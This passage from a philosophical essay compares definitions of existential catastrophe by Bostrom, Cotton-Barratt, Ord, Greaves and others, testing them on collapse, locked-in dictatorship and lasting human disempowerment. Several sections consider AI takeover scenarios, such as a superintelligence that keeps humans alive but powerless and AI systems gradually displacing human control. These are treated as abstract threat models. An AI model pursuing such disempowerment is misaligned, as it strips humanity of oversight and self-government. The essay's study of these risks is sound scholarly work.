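The definition lets "value" mean whatever we care about. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, thought this neutrality was misleading. They placed the definition, along with Bostrom's and Ord's, in a "techno-utopian approach" that assumes the best future is technologically advanced and full of people. They saw no reason why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should be appalled by a long future without industry. In their view, critics can at least argue with Bostrom's open commitment to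 technological progress, whereas with an abstract definition, readers and sometimes even the author can miss the author's assumptions.

They also asked how large the loss must be and how likely the loss must be to last. The definition settles the second question because expected value includes the chance of recovery, but the required size of the loss remains a matter of choice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had said online that they deliberately left value subjective and that the verdict should depend on one's moral framework. Another commenter had suggested that for Christians, proof that their religion was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. Using objective probabilities helps avoid this result, because the proof would only reveal what was already true.

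Cremer and Kemp are right that two people can agree on every fact about a collapse and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks a world of small farms is worth 60% of the best future will never count its arrival as one, even at the lower threshold. But the definition does make clear that the disagreement is about how much that world is worth. Cremer and Kemp would rather keep the study of extinction and global catastrophes separate from the ethics of which futures are good. Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar approach, treating extinction, collapse and disempowerment as separate endpoints rather than points on one scale of damage. That makes it easier to say what has happened, but not whether it is as bad as extinction.

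### Futures of middling value

A threshold is most useful if nearly all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom made this point in a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, but they argue that futures probably don't divide this way. Different groups might settle different parts of space, some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between zero and the best possible. A permanent dictatorship could also be almost anything from wonderful to hellish, depending on what the dictator wants.

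In one of their examples, governments can create a strong world government that eliminates a 1% risk of extinction this century but makes all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, they are choosing between a certain 95 and an expected 99. The 5% loss is far smaller than an existential catastrophe, but it outweighs the benefit of eliminating the 1% risk of extinction. MacAskill and Assadi proposed paying attention to a much wider class of "grand challenges", which alter the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

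A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum version of their paper, was less convinced because a valuable future may depend on getting many things right. If even a few mistakes would leave a future close to worthless, most futures would fall near the bottom.

In a comment to Ord, published with *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill separated how long humanity lasts from how good its future is on average. How long we last may well be all or nothing, since a species that survives the next thousand years might go on for billions, but average value can take any level. In lasting disempowerment and the locked-in regime, people survive and mainly the average changes, so a threshold is most arbitrary in these cases.

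### The four test cases

On the day of the collapse, the recovered and unrecovered cases are classified the same way, because the definition depends on the chance of recovery at that point and not on what happens later. If an unrecovered future is worth nothing, the collapse counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold when that chance is below one half, and at the 90% threshold when it is below one in ten. An unlikely recovery would then be a eucatastrophe, but it wouldn't change how the collapse is classified. The 300-year delay by itself matters little if the future lasts a million years, since it is only 0.03% of that time, but it is 30% of a future that lasts a thousand.

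The definition can later classify the two cases differently. If recovery was likely at first, the unrecovered collapse isn't an existential catastrophe when it happens. But as the chance of rebuilding dwindles over the centuries, the loss of expected value since the day before the collapse will eventually exceed either threshold, provided life without industry is worth little enough. Greaves also considered a definition based on the value actually lost, which would count the unrecovered collapse on the same condition, but not the recovered one. As with Bostrom's "failure" wording, nobody could be sure at the time whether a collapse counted.

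Whether lasting disempowerment counts depends almost entirely on how good the resulting society is. MacAskill and Assadi described a superintelligent AI that creates a nearly worthless future but keeps humans alive, much as we conserve giant pandas, and they called this an existential catastrophe. It would count at either threshold. Greaves noted that even if AI without feelings replaced us, the result need not be a catastrophe, provided the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives. If a disempowered society is worth 30% of what a free one would have been, the loss counts only at the 50% threshold, and if it is worth 60%, the loss counts at neither. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes life worthwhile will give the disempowered society a lower value. If people lose influence gradually, we also need Definition 4.4 to add up the steps.

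This definition succeeds most clearly with the locked-in regime. In Greaves's version, the chance of overthrowing the regime is about 1%. If life under it is worth nothing, the takeover destroys about 99% of expected value and counts as an existential catastrophe at both thresholds. If life under it is worse than not existing, the takeover destroys more expected value than extinction would. The takeover remains an existential catastrophe even if rebels later overthrow the regime.

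## Ord's definition: unrecoverable collapse and dystopia

Five years after he and Cotton-Barratt proposed a definition based on expected value, Ord returned to one based on potential. *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This is shorter than Bostrom's wording, partly because, as Greaves pointed out, Ord had no need to mention extinction separately when extinction destroys all our potential anyway. He also left out the word "permanent", though his discussion makes clear that the loss has to last. He set no technological standard, so a world of contented farmers could still count, but only because humanity might have achieved so much more.

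### Collapse and three kinds of dystopia

*The Precipice* sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they make permanent. Extinction leaves a world without people, and an unrecoverable collapse leaves one without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia civilisation survives, "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In a 2019 talk, Ord described a "world in ruins", where civilisation can never return, and a "world in chains" under a self-perpetuating totalitarian regime. In both, the huge range of futures now open to us shrinks to a few bad ones.

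Ord divides dystopias further by how many of the people living in them want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people, usually the rulers, want the system and the rest have to put up with it. An undesired dystopia, which nobody wants, can arise when each person's sensible choices add up to a result that everyone hates. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens loathe the system, but they keep obeying because they fear the others will kill them if they stop.

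A desired dystopia is one that most people want because they don't see what is wrong with it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Michael Aird's essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's examples. They include worlds that never recognise some serious injustice, worlds locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds where people deliberately replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines feel nothing.

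### Is disempowerment a dystopia?

Ord classifies dystopias by what people want once they are living in one, not by whether anyone chose to create it. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described could therefore be any of his three types, even though nobody plans it. In lasting disempowerment people are rich, and many of them may be glad to leave government to AI systems. If most are content, the result is a desired dystopia. If they all resent it but can't organise a way out, it is an undesired one. If a few people profit and block any change, it is an enforced one.

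It is less clear that a comfortable society can be a dystopia, since the phrase "little or no value" seems to rule it out. However, Ord also held that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compared this to parents who choose not to educate their child, who may ruin the child's prospects even though nobody suffers straight away. "Little value" must therefore mean little compared with what was possible, and a disempowered society could qualify even if everyone in it lived better than we do.

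In another essay for Convergence Analysis, Aird quoted Ord's explanation that our potential depends on what "the combined actions of each and every human" can bring about. Taken literally, this makes human agency part of the definition. Even if life is pleasant, humanity can achieve almost nothing in this sense if no human action can change anything important.

But Ord added that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we create. He focused on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If AI systems could do so too, their achievements would be part of humanity's potential, and humans' loss of influence would matter less. Ord's test for successors is therefore moral agency, whereas Bostrom's is intelligence and Greaves's is intelligence and sentience.

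### Unrecoverable and unrecovered

Bostrom wrote of "unrecovered" collapse, meaning that people never rebuild, while Ord writes of "unrecoverable" collapse, meaning that they can't. The difference matters when survivors could rebuild but never do, like the people with engineering textbooks and a religious taboo against machines. Bostrom's definition counts them as a case of permanent stagnation, but they don't seem to have suffered an unrecoverable collapse in Ord's sense.

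The obstacle to recovery can be social rather than physical. A totalitarian state controls people through surveillance, fear and the police, and Ord counts such a regime as unrecoverable if it can maintain itself indefinitely. By the same standard, a taboo could make a collapse unrecoverable if the survivors enforced it so thoroughly that no dissenter could ever succeed. A taboo that they could drop at any time wouldn't, even if they kept it for a million years, although an outside observer might be unable to tell the two societies apart.

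This matters for accumulative AI harm because much of the damage in the MISTER scenario is social. Distrust could delay recovery for generations, but it would make a collapse unrecoverable only if it persisted indefinitely, even after everyone who had seen a deepfake had died.

### Two readings of "potential"

Ord deliberately didn't specify how the set of possible futures determines our potential. According to Greaves, he considered two options in an endnote, and she rejected both.

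The first equates potential with the value of the best future still possible. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because a future that has become impossible can't become possible again. Greaves gave the example of someone who skips a party and so may never have the lifelong relationship they would have begun there.

One problem is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. The person might meet their soulmate some other way. Even after human extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together. If that possibility counts, extinction leaves our potential intact and isn't an existential catastrophe. If we exclude such events as unrealistic, we are already judging futures by their probability.

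Greaves's other objection used her version of the locked-in regime, Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch, in which people have about a 1% chance of escape. The best possible future is still as good as before the takeover, so on the first reading humanity has lost no potential. She thought the small chance of escape was welcome but did not stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe.

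The second reading equates potential with the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves replied that many of the scenarios people fear are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to act well. If everyone in a dictatorship acted as well as they could, the dictators would presumably step down.

In the earlier example of such a regime, the takeover cut ordinary expected value from 100 to 1. This disaster leaves potential almost unchanged on both readings, because the best possible future is still worth 100, and the expected value if everyone acts as well as possible is also close to 100.

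The second reading also removes one of Ord's own categories, the undesired dystopia. People could leave such a dystopia if they all acted together, as Alexander's citizens could by putting down their electrodes at the same moment, so if we assume ideal behaviour, they have lost none of their potential.

It also produces an odd result for AI. If AI systems control everything and would ignore people no matter how well people behaved, then ideal human behaviour changes nothing, and humanity's potential is gone. Lasting disempowerment by AI could therefore count as an existential catastrophe while a much harsher human dictatorship would not. The result changes if the AI systems are moral agents, because we would then have to assume that they act well too.

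Greaves concluded that existential catastrophe can in principle be defined by potential, but that when "potential" is properly understood, the definition is equivalent to one based on expected value. This reading handles dictatorships well but fits the ordinary meaning of "potential" less well. A talented student who will almost certainly waste her talent still has potential, although we expect little from her. Aird likewise distinguished an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. On Greaves's reading, that distinction disappears when the waste is nearly certain, and so does most of the difference between "unrecoverable" and "unrecovered".

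### Remote chances of recovery

Ord's own remarks count against the first reading. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he included in his definition collapses after which "there remains some remote chance of recovery". If full recovery is still possible, however unlikely, the best possible future is as good as it was before the collapse, so he can't have been measuring potential by that future alone.

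Ord left the thresholds vague, but required that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The first half could describe a loss of 51%, but the second is much stricter and seems closer to Greaves's 90% threshold than to her 50% one. Aird wanted the definition to say "the vast majority" of our potential, because "destruction" on its own could mean complete destruction. He put smaller lasting losses in a separate category, "non-existential trajectory changes", and stressed that these could still be important.

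Because Ord's definition allows for remote chances of recovery, it awkwardly implies that survivors who had a 1% chance of rebuilding and managed it have recovered from an unrecoverable collapse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made a similar complaint about Bostrom's word "permanent". Their solution would also work here, by counting the collapse as an existential catastrophe and the recovery as a eucatastrophe.

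### Does it have to be a single event?

Kasirzadeh presented Ord as a leading supporter of the decisive view of existential risk. She quoted him as using "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in total. She also quoted him as saying that an existential catastrophe must be "the point where we failed". If Ord meant this strictly, accumulative harms might not count as existential catastrophes, however badly they ended.

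Kasirzadeh's reference doesn't help establish the context. She cited page 20 of Ord (2020), *Existential risks to humanity*, a chapter in a United Nations report, but the chapter runs from page 106 to 111. Page 20 of the British edition of *The Precipice* is about the age of the universe and how long mammal species usually survive, so it doesn't help either.

The quoted words allow a milder interpretation. "The point where we failed" is the moment when the outcome is settled, which can come at the end of a slow process. Ord treats climate change this way. In passages that Aird quoted, he wrote that the main concern is not that we would meet our end this century, but that our actions now could "all but lock in" a later disaster, in which case the existential catastrophe happens now. When he estimated the risks over the next 100 years, he counted delayed disasters if the point of no return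 would fall within that period. He also described climate change as the combined result of small effects from everyone's choices, in a passage that Kasirzadeh quoted. Slow causes evidently don't disqualify a catastrophe for Ord, as long as there is a moment when our potential is lost.

An accumulative collapse can meet this condition, because Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes a triggering event. But the trigger may not be the point of no return. If society has already become so fragile that some shock is bound to cause a permanent collapse, the point of no return came before the trigger. It could also come after the trigger. If survivors could rebuild only as long as somebody understood the old manuals, the collapse would become unrecoverable when the last such person died, perhaps 60 years after the blackouts and possibly without anyone noticing.

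Lasting disempowerment may have no such moment. Aird quoted Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who described a world going off the rails without "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that it has done so. Christiano's description is about what people recognise, so there might still be a decisive moment that everyone missed, such as the last day a government could have switched off its AI systems without starving its citizens. But people could also lose control gradually, with each year making it a little harder to regain and no single year being decisive.

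Strictly applied, the single-event requirement would then exclude lasting disempowerment, even though people would end up in the same position as if a machine had seized power overnight. That seems a good reason to drop the requirement. Ord's definition doesn't contain the word "event", and destruction can be slow. The sea can destroy a village over 200 years without any single wave destroying it. Aird likewise argued that our potential could be destroyed slowly, or without anyone noticing.

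It is still reasonable to count only events as catastrophes. Greaves thought it natural to call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but not humanity's failure ever to build one. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. Similarly, the collapse is an event even though the survivors' failure to rebuild is not, so whether the collapse counts depends on how much it reduced their chances of rebuilding.

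### Existential risk factors

Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one, such as war between great powers. The collapse followed by recovery could also be a risk factor, because for 300 years people would be badly placed to deflect an asteroid or develop a vaccine.

Suppose humanity's total risk of an existential catastrophe is 10% without the collapse and 15% with it (these numbers are made up). Preventing a collapse that would otherwise be certain then reduces the risk by five percentage points, which is as valuable as removing a direct threat of the same size. The manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks that build up before the trigger in the MISTER story can also be risk factors, so someone who doubts that they would lead to an unrecoverable collapse could still think they matter for humanity's long-term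 future.

If we measure potential by expected value, a risk factor and an existential catastrophe differ only in degree. A collapse that raised the risk of later extinction from 10% to 95% would destroy about 94% of expected value. The collapse itself would count as an existential catastrophe, even before anyone knew whether extinction would follow.

### Applying the definition to the four outcomes

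Ord explicitly excluded "new dark ages" that don't permanently destroy humanity's potential, so a collapse followed by recovery doesn't normally count. It does count if recovery was only a remote possibility when the collapse happened.

Under Ord's definition, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors had no more than a remote chance of rebuilding. If they had a fair chance but never rebuilt, Ord's definition excludes the collapse, although Bostrom would still call it permanent stagnation. To count, AI harms that bring civilisation down must therefore also leave no more than a remote chance of recovery.

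Lasting disempowerment is permanent by definition, so whether it counts under Ord's definition depends on how much potential is left. A society worth 30% of what a free one could have been has lost most of its potential, but "very little remains" hardly describes it. One worth 5% would count. If potential means what humans can achieve through their own actions, lasting disempowerment counts even when life is good, unless the AI systems are moral agents and therefore part of "humanity".

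The locked-in regime is an enforced dystopia with a remote chance of escape, and Ord includes such regimes among existential catastrophes in his remarks. It counts as one if we measure potential by expected value, as Greaves recommended, but not under either reading in Ord's endnote.
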